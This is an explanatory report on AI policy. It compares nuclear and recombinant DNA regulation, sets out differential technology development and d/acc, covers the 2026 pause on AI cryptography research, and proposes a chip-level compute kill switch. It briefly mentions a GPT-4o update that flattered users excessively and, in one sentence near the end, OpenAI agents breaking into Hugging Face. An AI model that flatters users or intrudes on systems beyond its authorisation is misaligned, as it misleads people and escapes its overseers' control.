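The later rows probably understate the problem, because the agency left out plants due to open after 1986. Costs were climbing well before March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Reactors begun in 1968–69 cost 70% more than those begun in the two years before, and they took less than nine years to build on average, so they were typically finished before the accident.

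In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published the most widely cited study of how the accident affected costs. It covers 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those built worldwide, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. The Institute, where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, favours nuclear power. American reactors that were under construction at the time of the accident and opened later had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier reactors, and took 2.2 times as long to build. These are overnight costs, which exclude interest, so interest on the longer construction doesn't explain the difference.

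Lovering and her co-authors did not calculate how much of the cost increase was due to safety rules. Their data also show that costs rose steeply before the accident. According to the Cato Institute, costs rose 190% over the series of 48 reactors that opened before the accident, and 50% to 200% over the 51 that opened after it.

Nordhaus thinks regulation explains much of the earlier rise too. In the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, he points to the 1971 Calvert Cliffs ruling, in which a federal court held that reactor licensing had to comply fully with a new environmental law. Licensing stopped for about two years while the AEC rewrote its rules. Reactors completed under the new rules took over two years longer than earlier ones and cost about 25% more, which is a substantial increase but much too small to account for a near tripling of costs.

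Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), whose earlier work Lovering and her co-authors had criticised, responded sharply in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*. They objected that leaving out interest hides much of the harm from slow construction. They agreed that the accident had raised costs, partly through regulation, but pointed out that 40% of American cancellations came before it. They argued that the industry was already in trouble because of changing competition and unreliable growth in electricity demand. They also complained that the data were unavailable, though the Breakthrough Institute has since put them online.

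Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, came closest to measuring the share of rising costs due to safety rules. They first broke down the rise in cost of one standard design between 1976 and 1987, and found that indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of it. This figure describes what the money bought, not why it was spent, so it does not measure the cost of regulation, although people sometimes treat it that way. The causes included rules that kept changing and poor management. Interviews at building sites suggested that skilled workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because they were waiting for materials and tools, working in overcrowded areas or getting in the way of other crews.

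They then studied the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. Its cost more than doubled from 1976 to 2017, and they attributed about 30% of the increase to direct interference from safety work, such as inspections and quality checks that slowed construction. The full effect of safety rules was probably larger, since engineers also changed the design partly for safety, and the researchers could not separate that motive from the others. The direct cost of the building was only 3–4% of the total cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987, so the 30% figure may not hold for the rest of the plant.

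Other evidence suggests that builders could have done much better under the same rules. The Energy Information Administration found that utilities managing their own construction spent about 35% less than those that hired outside managers. St. Lucie 2, a Florida reactor under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident, took only six years to build. South Korea's costs fell by about half over 25 years as a single state-owned company repeatedly built the same design. Koomey and colleagues warn, however, that these figures come from the company and that no one has independently audited them.

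Safety rules considerably raised the cost of building American reactors, but nobody has shown that they caused most of the increase. They raised costs the most when they changed during construction. Even under stable rules, a badly managed project would still have been expensive.

### When rules ratchet

Nordhaus, who blames regulation more than most, doesn't think "ratchet" is the right word, because regulation grew in two sudden jumps, after Calvert Cliffs and after Three Mile Island, in Nordhaus's view, rather than through the usual picture of small rules piling up each year. But regulation that increases suddenly after a shock and then stays in place is still a ratchet. After Three Mile Island, the NRC suspended licensing and issued hundreds of new requirements, many of which applied to existing plants. According to the Breakthrough Institute, the accident exposed people nearby to an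 average dose about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray, and long-term studies found no detectable effect on their health.

The incentives favoured tighter regulation. NRC officials who approved a dangerous reactor would share the blame for an accident, but not for the pollution from a coal plant that stayed open because a reactor was never built. Nuclear companies had less reason than most businesses to resist stricter rules. State regulators usually let utilities recover their costs from customers, and the Breakthrough Institute argues that this made both utilities and their suppliers indifferent to rising costs. Opponents of nuclear power could also use licensing hearings and the courts to delay a plant.

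The NRC eventually limited its own demands, but only after American utilities had stopped ordering reactors. In the late 1980s it adopted a rule that most new requirements for existing plants must improve safety substantially and by enough to justify their cost.

Regulation began to loosen more broadly only recently. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which required the NRC to change its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to set clearer limits on design changes during construction. As Pielke notes, Congress has not put those limits into law, so a later administration could revisit them.

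The NRC then proposed to abolish ALARA, McDermott (2026) reported that July in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*. Maximum doses would stay the same, and precautions would become stricter as a worker's dose approached the limit. The Energy Department had already dropped ALARA. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the aim was to remove ambiguity, and did not expect major changes at large existing plants. Pappas points out that people living near nuclear sites could receive higher doses, with uncertain effects on their health. Brumfiel (2026) reported in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* that in late August the NRC was still preparing to make the change.

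These reforms show that rules that have tightened over time can be loosened again. But ALARA had been in force for about 50 years, and the reforms took both rapidly growing demand for electricity, partly from AI data centres, and direct pressure from a president. The NIH, by contrast, began relaxing its recombinant DNA guidelines after two and a half years.

The two histories differ on all five of the questions that this report asks about each measure.

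| Question | Recombinant DNA | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| How much did it cover? | Two types of experiment, then a graded scale of precautions | Every commercial reactor, including those half built |
| What triggered it? | The kind of DNA and the organism receiving it | An application for a licence, or a new rule at any time |
| What ended it? | Evidence about the hazard, or better containment | Nothing in the rules themselves |
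| What enforcement did it need? | Pressure from colleagues, then the threat of losing grants | Federal licences, inspectors and court cases |
| What did it cost outside its target? | Delay and expensive laboratories for harmless experiments | Fewer reactors and more pollution from coal |

Having the biologists write the rules for their own work plausibly made a large difference. Excessive caution would have held back their own research, so they had good reason to find out whether it was necessary. They also cared about what the research might achieve, so they weighed its benefits without being told to. The weakness of self-regulation is that the same interests could have led them to play down a real danger, and the public would have had little say.

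Public hostility was also a factor, though not a full explanation, since recombinant DNA alarmed many people in 1976 and 1977 too. But biologists already had guidelines to show worried legislators, along with a growing body of reassuring evidence. The guidelines provided for revision, so the NIH could relax them without admitting defeat or asking Congress to repeal a law.

Regulation is therefore most likely to tighten and not loosen again when a frightening event puts pressure on a regulator responsible only for safety, new rules apply to projects already under way, and nobody is responsible for removing rules that are no longer needed. Nuclear regulation met all of these conditions, while recombinant DNA regulation met almost none of them.

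### What two cases can and cannot show

Two cases are too few to show how often safety rules tighten without later loosening, though their opposite outcomes can suggest causes. These two also differed in so many ways that no one can be sure which differences mattered, and the most important may have been luck. Recombinant DNA research never had an accident like Three Mile Island, and its hazard turned out to be small. If a laboratory had caused an outbreak in 1977, Congress might well have passed one of those bills, and the provisions for loosening the rules might have made little difference.

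The moratorium did not show that a voluntary halt can restrain everyone, because the 1974 letter calling for it could only influence people who cared what other scientists thought of them. During the same years, the Soviet Union was secretly setting up Biopreparat, a biological weapons programme whose scientists later used genetic engineering to make pathogens more dangerous.

A critic could also object that AI resembles neither technology. In 1974 a small academic community did the recombinant DNA research, relying heavily on public grants and with nothing to sell, whereas the companies that build frontier AI models compete for an enormous market. A reactor is large, stays in one place and takes years to build, so it is easy to regulate, but a change of rules can also easily ruin the project. Developers can train an AI model in months and copy it in minutes, so new rules would waste less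 of their work, but developers could also move that work elsewhere more easily.

The objection is a good reason not to predict the course of AI from either case. It is a weaker reason to think AI laws would avoid the ratchet seen in nuclear regulation, because that ratchet came from the incentives of regulators, courts and companies, which could be much the same for any technology. An AI agency held responsible only for safety could behave as the NRC did.

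The comparison with recombinant DNA has a different weakness. The biologists could end their halt quickly because they could test the dangers they feared on mice in a sealed laboratory. Nobody has a comparable experiment to show that an AI system far more capable than today's would be safe, so a halt on such systems with the same condition for ending as the 1974 letter might last for decades. An accelerationist would take that as a reason never to begin one, while a safety advocate would reply that developers should not build something whose dangers they cannot test.

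## Differential technology development: changing the order of inventions

Differential technology development is an alternative to halting a dangerous technology. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that protection arrives before anyone needs it. The idea comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper on threats to humanity's survival.

Bostrom doubted that bans would work. If a technology has large commercial potential, and making it takes no rare materials or huge factories, someone will probably develop it. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, because a little cheating does little damage, but a single breach could be fatal with machines that copy themselves in the wild. Bostrom thought people had more control over the order in which technologies arrive. In biology, for example, he wanted to promote vaccines,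 antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

Bostrom wanted technology to keep advancing. He counted "technological arrest", a permanent failure to develop, as an existential disaster in its own right. He even recommended getting superintelligence early, because it could help people deal with other dangers. Accelerationists could endorse that advice, but many people who use his principle today would delay superintelligence before any other technology. This disagreement shows how hard it is to sort technologies in advance.

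Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors developed the principle further in 2022. They distinguished technologies that increase a given risk from several kinds that reduce it. A defensive technology, such as a vaccine against an engineered virus, limits the harm that another technology can do. A safety technology, such as the containment building around a reactor, makes the risky technology itself less dangerous. A substitute, such as a solar panel in place of a coal plant, does the same job with less risk. Most other technologies, such as dishwashers and passenger jets, make little difference to the risk, so the principle gives no reason to slow them.

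Someone still has to identify the important technologies early enough and be able to change their timing. Sandbrink and his co-authors thought both were sometimes possible. *Risk-sensitive innovation*, a journal article with a similar proposal, gives low-emission energy as an example of success. But governments that subsidised solar panels already knew how coal affected the climate, and nobody knows as much about future AI systems.

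Speeding up a protective technology mostly takes money, but delaying a dangerous one can take as much policing as a ban. Bostrom defended using force, as a last resort, against a country that develops dangerous nanotechnology without adequate regulation.

### A worked example

Suppose a dangerous technology arrives in year 5 and protection against it arrives in year 10. The chance of disaster is 4% in each of the five years between. The chance of avoiding disaster in all five is 0.96^5, or 81.5%, so the total risk is 18.5%.

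| What changes | Danger arrives | Protection arrives | Gap | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 5 | Year 10 | 5 years | 18.5% |
| All technology moves twice as fast | Year 2.5 | Year 5 | 2.5 years | 9.7% |
| Only the protection speeds up | Year 5 | Year 6 | 1 year | 4% |
| Only the danger slows down | Year 9 | Year 10 | 1 year | 4% |

Doubling the speed of all technology would nearly halve the risk, which is a good argument for acceleration. Halving the speed would stretch the gap between the danger and the protection against it to ten years and raise the risk to 33.5%. Stopping all technology just after the danger arrived would raise the chance of disaster within 50 years to 87%, because the protection would never come. Stopping just before the danger arrived would avoid it completely, so whether a general halt is safe depends heavily on whether the danger is already here.

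Changing the order works better than doubling the speed, and it leaves the rest of technology alone. Its benefit also depends less on what causes the risk. The table assumes that risk builds up over time, as it does when criminals might misuse a technology that already exists. Other risks come from each new step. For example, a company that trains a more capable model risks losing control of it, whether the previous model came out three months or three years earlier.

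Suppose five untested steps separate a danger from the protection against it, and each step carries a 4% risk. The total risk is 18.5%, and doubling the speed of development doesn't change it, because developers still take the same five steps. If hurrying makes them test less and the risk of each step rises to 8%, the total rises to 34%. Getting the protection after one step instead of five, with the risk per step still at 4%, cuts the total to 4%.

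The example favors differential development by assuming that the protection works perfectly and that someone knows how to bring it forward by four years.

### Growth models

Economists have built fuller versions of this argument. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner let the yearly risk depend on how advanced technology is and how much society gives up for safety. If technology moves faster, society spends less time at each level of risk, so the total risk falls for the same reason as in the table. In their model, people also pay more for safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The yearly risk can therefore rise for a while and then fall, and faster growth brings the safer period forward.

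Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result applies when all technology accelerates together. It also assumes that governments use growing wealth to make reasonably good safety policy, and that speed itself adds little to the risk. They accept that acceleration can raise the total risk if policy fails badly enough or if speed itself is dangerous. People who think AI companies are racing to build systems they can't control would say that policy is failing this badly and that the speed is dangerous.

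Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) how long society should use a technology that brings rapid growth and a risk of extinction. In the simplest version of his model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Growth and risk end when society switches it off. Jones assumes that people initially value a year of life at six times their yearly consumption. A 1% risk of death is then as bad for them as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% they gain, so they should keep using AI. Life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as they get richer, and they should stop when the ratio reaches ten.

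The stopping time depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, they should carry on for 40 years. By then their consumption would be 55 times as high, and they would have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. Jones also found that people should accept more risk if AI would lengthen their lives as well as make them richer.

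Jones's simple model makes the assumption that Manheim criticised, that a world without further progress is safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume the opposite, that existing technology stays dangerous after growth stops. A long pause looks much better under Jones's assumption than under theirs. We can't tell from the models which assumption is right for AI, because the economists chose the risk figures rather than measuring them.

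### When safety research speeds up AI

Differential development requires advancing safety more than danger. This is difficult in AI because research that makes models safer often makes them more capable too. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one. A second model learns from those choices to predict which answers people will prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly.

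Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017. They wanted a way to give AI systems goals that nobody could write down as a formula. Using about 900 human comparisons, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small language model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The method made models better at doing what users asked, which is part of safety, but it also made them much easier to sell. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, whose success set off a commercial race.

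Human feedback can also make a model more appealing without making it safer. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users excessively. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, and concluded that this had weakened the part that kept flattery in check.

Safety testing can also produce dangerous knowledge. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found in July with its Claude Mythos Preview model. One seriously weakened HAWK, a new scheme for signing digital messages. The other worked against a simplified form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack threatened any system in use, but the researchers had to produce attacks to learn whether the model was good at finding them.

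In a 2023 reply to critics of RLHF, Christiano said he thought its effect on the pace of AI was modest, and that avoiding it would have led people to underestimate what models could do, with a more sudden jump later. This is hard to check because we can't observe what would have happened if researchers had not worked on RLHF.

Another reply is that research can help even if it speeds up both the protection and the danger. In the worked example, a project that brought the protection forward by four years and the danger by one would leave a gap of two years, and the risk would fall from 18.5% to 7.8%. If it instead brought the protection forward by one year and the danger by three, the gap would be seven years and the risk would rise to 24.9%. A funder therefore has to estimate which of the two a project speeds up more. AI companies are poorly placed to do this impartially, since they can sell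 the capabilities.

Some protective technologies, such as better vaccines and air filters, do little to advance AI capabilities. They are central to Vitalik Buterin's defensive accelerationism (d/acc). New cryptography is another example, and it became urgent in late 2026.

### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never communicated agree on a secret, and lets anyone check who signed a message. The older systems, such as RSA and elliptic curves, rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time but a large quantum computer could. NIST, the US standards agency, therefore ran a public competition for replacements and published the first of these "post-quantum" standards in 2024. The replacements were invented before anyone had built a quantum computer large enough to be a threat, but installing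 them everywhere was going to take years.

It then appeared that AI might help break the older cryptography before its replacement was fully installed. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's new standards, which rest on different mathematics.

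The companies' response followed both halves of Bostrom's principle. They tried to delay the danger by withholding their methods, restricting access to the findings and strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They also sought to speed up the protection by bringing forward their own switch to the new standards, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

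The National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects sensitive government networks, also worked on both halves. On 2 December, it publicly called for a faster switch. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had privately asked the companies to pause this research. The companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency wanted any further research done by a small team in close contact with it.

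*NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that Anthropic's cryptography research had been on hold since October, Google's had nearly stopped in November, and OpenAI had paused too. The NSA was also considering longer-term rules that would require security clearances for people doing sensitive code-breaking work, limit what commercial users could do with AI in this area, and give the agency a first look at significant findings.

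*AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes this as a pause on AI research, "but only into cryptography". It covers one subject at three companies, which otherwise remain free to develop AI. It therefore shows that people can slow a dangerous line of research, at least for a few weeks, without slowing everything else.

It does much worse on when it should end, because nobody has published an exit condition. An obvious one is that important systems have moved to the new standards. Attacks on the old standards will then do much less harm, though still some, because a spy can record encrypted messages today and read them when an attack becomes practical. Accelerationists also have reason to worry that restrictions will tighten but not loosen. VandeHei reports that the administration has quietly rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and outsiders can't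 argue for loosening restrictions that they can't read.

### Goldwasser's case against slowing

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*) supports careful disclosure and closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, but she distinguishes publishing a discovery carefully from delaying it. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed. She also argues that mathematical discoveries won't stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause won't prevent adversaries from making them. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest in the field.

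Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their joint statement, which did not mention a pause. Their experience partly supports her, because they found weaknesses separately within months of each other, and others may do the same. However, both were using unreleased models that few competitors could match, and even a short delay is useful while organisations are replacing their cryptography.

The value of a pause depends largely on how an adversary would obtain an attack. A pause delays the danger if the adversary would most likely steal the attack from an American company or use the company's commercial models. But if the adversary would more likely discover it independently, the danger arrives just as soon, and the pause leaves defenders less prepared because they know less about it.

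A pause could also weaken the protection itself. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of NIST's new standards. According to the company's summary, quoted in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026), one paper contained a quantum algorithm that doesn't threaten the key sizes people use but lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in the "structured" lattices on which both standards rely. The other three raised its confidence in unstructured lattices. If such work stops, the world will move to the new standards after researchers have tested them less thoroughly.

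Anthropic could publish the attack on HAWK without endangering anyone, because HAWK was a candidate for future use and no production system depended on it. Other people could also check the attack easily, since it recovered keys from a weaker version of the scheme in a few hours and anyone could run the code, as *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out. In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), thought that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", meaning code-breaking, because the world was still choosing its new algorithms. Publishing a weakness in a system that billions of people already use is riskier, because it helps attackers immediately and defenders only after they have replaced the system.

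### Buterin's complaint about secrecy

Withholding a method is easier to justify than leaving people unsure what is broken. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the NSA, said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA's own notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's article *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

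Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain network Ethereum, complained on 6 December that nobody with direct knowledge was "willing to come out and say useful things directly". He had to judge the network's safety from rumours, which led him to warn that an elliptic curve securing part of it was "maybe within nation-state reach", according to Torpey (2026), in *Ethereum Founder Says Part of the Network's Cryptography Is 'No Longer Comfortably Safe'*. A company can order its engineers to install new cryptography, but a blockchain's many independent operators have to agree on a change, and they need to know which parts to replace first.

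The companies could name the affected algorithms and keep the attacks secret. That would help defenders set priorities, but it would also tell attackers where to look, and knowing that an attack exists can make it easier to find. The names would add little to existing advice for organisations that can replace all their old cryptography at once. Buterin's complaint is stronger for everyone else, because they will have to rely on the old systems for longer without knowing which to trust.

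## Defensive accelerationism

Buterin's complaint about secrecy fits defensive accelerationism (d/acc), a programme he has been developing since 2023. Its supporters share the accelerationists' enthusiasm for technology but want to choose which technologies to speed up. They take the idea of choosing the order of inventions from differential technology development and add a political condition, that protection should not depend on giving a few people power over everyone else.

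*My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) responds to Andreessen's manifesto, published a month earlier. Buterin agreed with much of it. He wrote that technology's benefits are so large that even a decade of delay would be extremely harmful, and that on a chart of life expectancy the world wars are only dips in a steep rise. But he thought the direction of progress mattered as well as its speed, and that profit-seeking companies would not find the right direction by themselves. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it. Solar panels became cheap after decades of concern about the climate led governments and companies to pay for the research.

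He also thought AI called for unusual caution, because it is a new kind of mind that could overtake ours. It might kill everyone. It might also make a dictatorship permanent, since a ruler with AI surveillance and robot soldiers would no longer need the cooperation of officials and troops, who have sometimes refused orders.

This second fear made Buterin suspicious of safety plans that give a small group extreme power and hope it behaves well. He ran nine small online polls of his followers, who are not a representative sample of the public, asking whether they would rather have one organisation monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year lead or have everyone's AI delayed by ten years. Delay won all nine, seven of them by at least two to one. The results led him to wonder whether an outright ban on extremely advanced AI research, perhaps with an exception for medicine, might be more popular than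 licensing a few companies, so even the first version of d/acc left room for a halt.

### What the "d" stands for

The "d" stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential. A technology favours defence if it helps people protect themselves more than it helps others harm them. Buterin's model is Switzerland, whose mountains make it hard to invade, so its people have been able to leave much power with local governments. People on an open plain are more likely to need a strong ruler to protect them.

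Good defences can also make coercion less necessary. If computers are secure, the police have less reason to invade people's privacy in search of hackers. If vaccines arrive quickly, governments have less reason to confine people to their homes.

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) explains the programme by describing what happens when each part is missing. Without defence, decentralised acceleration leaves everyone exposed to attack until somebody seizes power as their protector. Without decentralisation, people have to trust a central authority that may itself be the source of the danger. Without acceleration, they lose the benefits of growth, and whoever cheats gets ahead. Buterin accepts that holding technology back has sometimes worked, as with nuclear weapons so far, but he says such strategies "cannot work forever".

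### Four kinds of defence

Physical defence includes missile shields, but Buterin thinks resilient infrastructure is more underrated. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, so a town with its own power, food and satellite internet would be more likely to survive. His example is Starlink, which kept Ukraine online after Russia's invasion. But Ukraine's army also used it to direct drones, so an internet connection can also support attacks.

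Buterin illustrates biological defence with an imagined pandemic in 2042. A day after scientists sequence the virus, people can download an update that lets their pocket air testers detect it. Filters already clean most indoor air. About 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, and the outbreak dies out within two months.

Filtered air and individual precautions could plausibly shrink an outbreak without school closures. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and filtered air reduces that to 1.8. If 60% of people take precautions that prevent four-fifths of the infections they would otherwise cause, the number falls to 1.8 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8), or about 0.94. Because this is below one, each round of infections is smaller than the last. The result depends on people having installed the filters years earlier.

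Cyber defence covers attacks where it is easy to agree on who the attacker is. Buterin's favourite tool is the zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. For example, a passport contains data that a government has digitally signed. A phone could use that signature to prove to a website that the phone's owner is a citizen of a certain country and has not already registered. The website could then keep out large numbers of fake accounts without learning who its users are.

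Information defence covers disputes about who is in the wrong, such as arguments over whether a post is misleading. On X, Community Notes lets users attach corrections to posts and rate each other's corrections. Its algorithm estimates how much of each rating comes from the rater's political viewpoint and discounts that part. A note that 200 people on each side like therefore does better than one that 900 people on one side like and everyone on the other side rejects.

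### Liability first

In 2023 Buterin had no specific plan for slowing dangerous AI. The criticism he found most convincing came from AI safety advocates, who said that speeding up good technologies might work if strong AI were 50 years away, but would not be enough if it were three years away and superintelligence followed three years later. His 2025 essay responds with two proposals, the milder one first.

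He worried that rules in general tend to fit the technology of the day. He thought cost thresholds like those in California's SB 1047 were already out of date, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for about $6 million. He also worried that governments would exempt their own armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

His first choice was therefore liability, which makes people pay for harm they cause and does not require legislators to predict how AI will develop. Suppose a criminal uses an online AI service to take over the machines in a biology laboratory and make a dangerous virus. Four parties might have to pay:

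- **The user**, who decided what to do with the AI. Buterin likes this option best because it encourages people to build tools that follow their users' intentions and discourages AI systems that act for themselves.
- **The deployer**, the company that ran the service. It can usually afford to pay more than a criminal can.
- **The developer**, the company that trained the model and had a lot of influence over how safe it was.
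- **The laboratory**, whose machines the AI took over. This is the most unusual suggestion, and it would give every owner of important equipment a reason to secure it.

The usual objection to user liability is that many users have little money or are anonymous. Buterin replies that an AI developer's average customer has something to lose and will demand safe products, but he accepts that someone richer should share the responsibility. Sharing it could be hard for developers of free models, since they can't control how strangers use their work. He would make liability depend partly on control, so a company that keeps control of its model would have more duties than one that gives it away.

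Liability can't fully cover the most extreme harms, whoever the defendant is. A company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, and no court can collect damages after human extinction. Mandatory insurance could help with the first problem but not the second.

### A pause built into chips

If Buterin became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. A three-month training run would take two and a half years with a tenth of the computing power, or 25 years with a hundredth.

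Manufacturers would put a secure component in every industrial-scale AI chip. The chip would need digital signatures from three major international bodies each week to keep running, and at least one of those bodies would have no military ties. The signatures would not be tied to a particular chip, so the same set would work for all of them. A government therefore could not shut down its competitors' chips while quietly authorising its own army's. Consumer devices would be exempt, which is why the target is 90–99% rather than 100%.

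Buterin prefers this kind of pause to others for several reasons. It would burden developers little until someone used it. The quality of AI has depended heavily on computing power across several generations, so a limit on chips should go out of date more slowly than a limit on training costs. People would resist extending the scheme to laptops because going online every week would be a nuisance. He also prefers it to a plan by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in which the United States would win the AI race and then force limits on China.

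Because the chips stop by default under this design, any one of the three bodies could halt the world's large AI systems by failing to sign, whether out of caution, because of a technical fault or under government pressure. Chips that run until they receive an order to stop would avoid this problem, but an owner could block the order by unplugging the network cable. Chips sold before the scheme began would also lack the component, so governments would have to agree on it years before they needed it.

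Buterin expects a year of work in "wartime mode" to be worth a hundred years of complacency, but he offers no evidence for that figure. Covid-19 vaccines took under a year when ten years was normal, which suggests a gain closer to tenfold, and even that relied on a method scientists had been developing for decades. He also calls both proposals temporary, because in five years a laptop may be able to do what needs a supercomputer today.

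### Is this still a middle position?

The two proposals differ greatly on the five questions used for every measure.

| Question | Liability | Hardware pause |
|---|---|---|
| How much does it cover? | AI use that causes damage | Almost all large-scale AI computing, harmless or not |
| What triggers it? | Damage that a victim can prove in court | Warning signs that near-superintelligent AI risks a catastrophe |
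| What ends it? | Compensation | A decision by all three bodies to sign again |
| What enforcement does it need? | Ordinary courts | Control of chip factories and random inspections in every major country |
| What does it cost outside its target? | Lawsuits and extra caution | Most existing AI services for as long as it lasts |

An accelerationist can fairly say that someone who wants a switch to turn off most of the world's AI no longer holds a middle position. The same chips train new models and run old ones, so the pause would take away tools that doctors and engineers already use. The signers would also have the same incentives as nuclear regulators to be too cautious. Buterin mentions a pause of one or two years, but nothing in the chip would enforce that limit.

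He answers that the switch is for an emergency and that AI would develop normally until then. This differs greatly from a permanent cap on computing power. Even during the pause, the rest of technology could continue, though research that depended on large AI models would slow. His programme therefore remains a middle position as long as nobody uses the switch. To preserve that position, the governments that set up the scheme would need to define in writing what counts as a warning sign and make the signers justify each further month of a halt.

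Keeping such a tool in reserve is no longer an unusual idea. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) describes a strategy from RAND, a research organisation that often advises the US government. RAND recommends tracking computing power at home and abroad, developing technology to verify international agreements, and preparing "break-glass plans" for a crisis. The strategy's aims include securing an American advantage, so it does not oppose technology in general. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) likewise imagines the two countries combining several verification methods after a warning shot.

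### What people have built and funded

The oldest source of money is Balvi, a fund that grew out of a large accidental gain in 2021 from Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency. Balvi pays for work against Covid and other airborne diseases, including air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, cheap tests and the open-source vaccine projects RaDVaC and PopVax. It requires everything it funds to be open source, which makes the results easier to copy and inspect but harder to sell.

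The best-known private programme came from Entrepreneurs First, a London investor that helps people start companies. Matt Clifford, who ran the programme, had advised the British government on creating its AI Safety Institute. *Introducing def/acc at EF* (Clifford, 2024) distinguishes regulating a dangerous technology ("blunt the spear") from building protection against it ("strengthen the shield"), which the programme was meant to do. Founders received living expenses for 12 weeks, and those Clifford chose to back got $125,000 for 8% of their company, plus another $125,000 that would convert into shares later. Microsoft added cloud computing credits.

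These sums are tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model, and they show only that investors were willing to try. Some of the software, however, has been used. Hundreds of people used Zupass, an app based on zero-knowledge proofs, at a two-month gathering that Buterin organised in 2023, and thousands later used it for tickets to an Ethereum conference. Community Notes reaches far more people, but Twitter began testing it in 2021, before d/acc had a name. Much of what Buterin lists as d/acc would probably exist without the label.

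### Tools that serve both sides

Buterin admits that some technologies are hard to classify. Nuclear technology, for example, favours attack when used in weapons but favours neither side when used for power. He compares defence to freedom, a word people find useful although they argue about whether taxes reduce it. The distinction between attack and defence works for air filters and missiles, but less well for AI that finds flaws in software, because attackers and defenders can run the same program and differ only in whether they then exploit the flaws or fix them.

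DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested the defensive use of AI in a contest that ended in August 2025. The finalists built AI systems that searched widely used software for flaws and wrote repairs with no human help. The systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied repairs for 11. The average task cost about $150, so a volunteer project that cannot pay for a security team might afford this kind of protection.

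But repair lagged behind discovery, even under contest conditions. Outside a contest, a repair protects people only after they install it, and an attacker needs only one flaw that somebody has left unrepaired. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the cryptographic discoveries later that year meant that every organisation using the older systems had to replace them. The defence was ready in time, but too few organisations had installed it. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that eight large companies, including Apple, Amazon and Cloudflare, joined in urging a rapid change.

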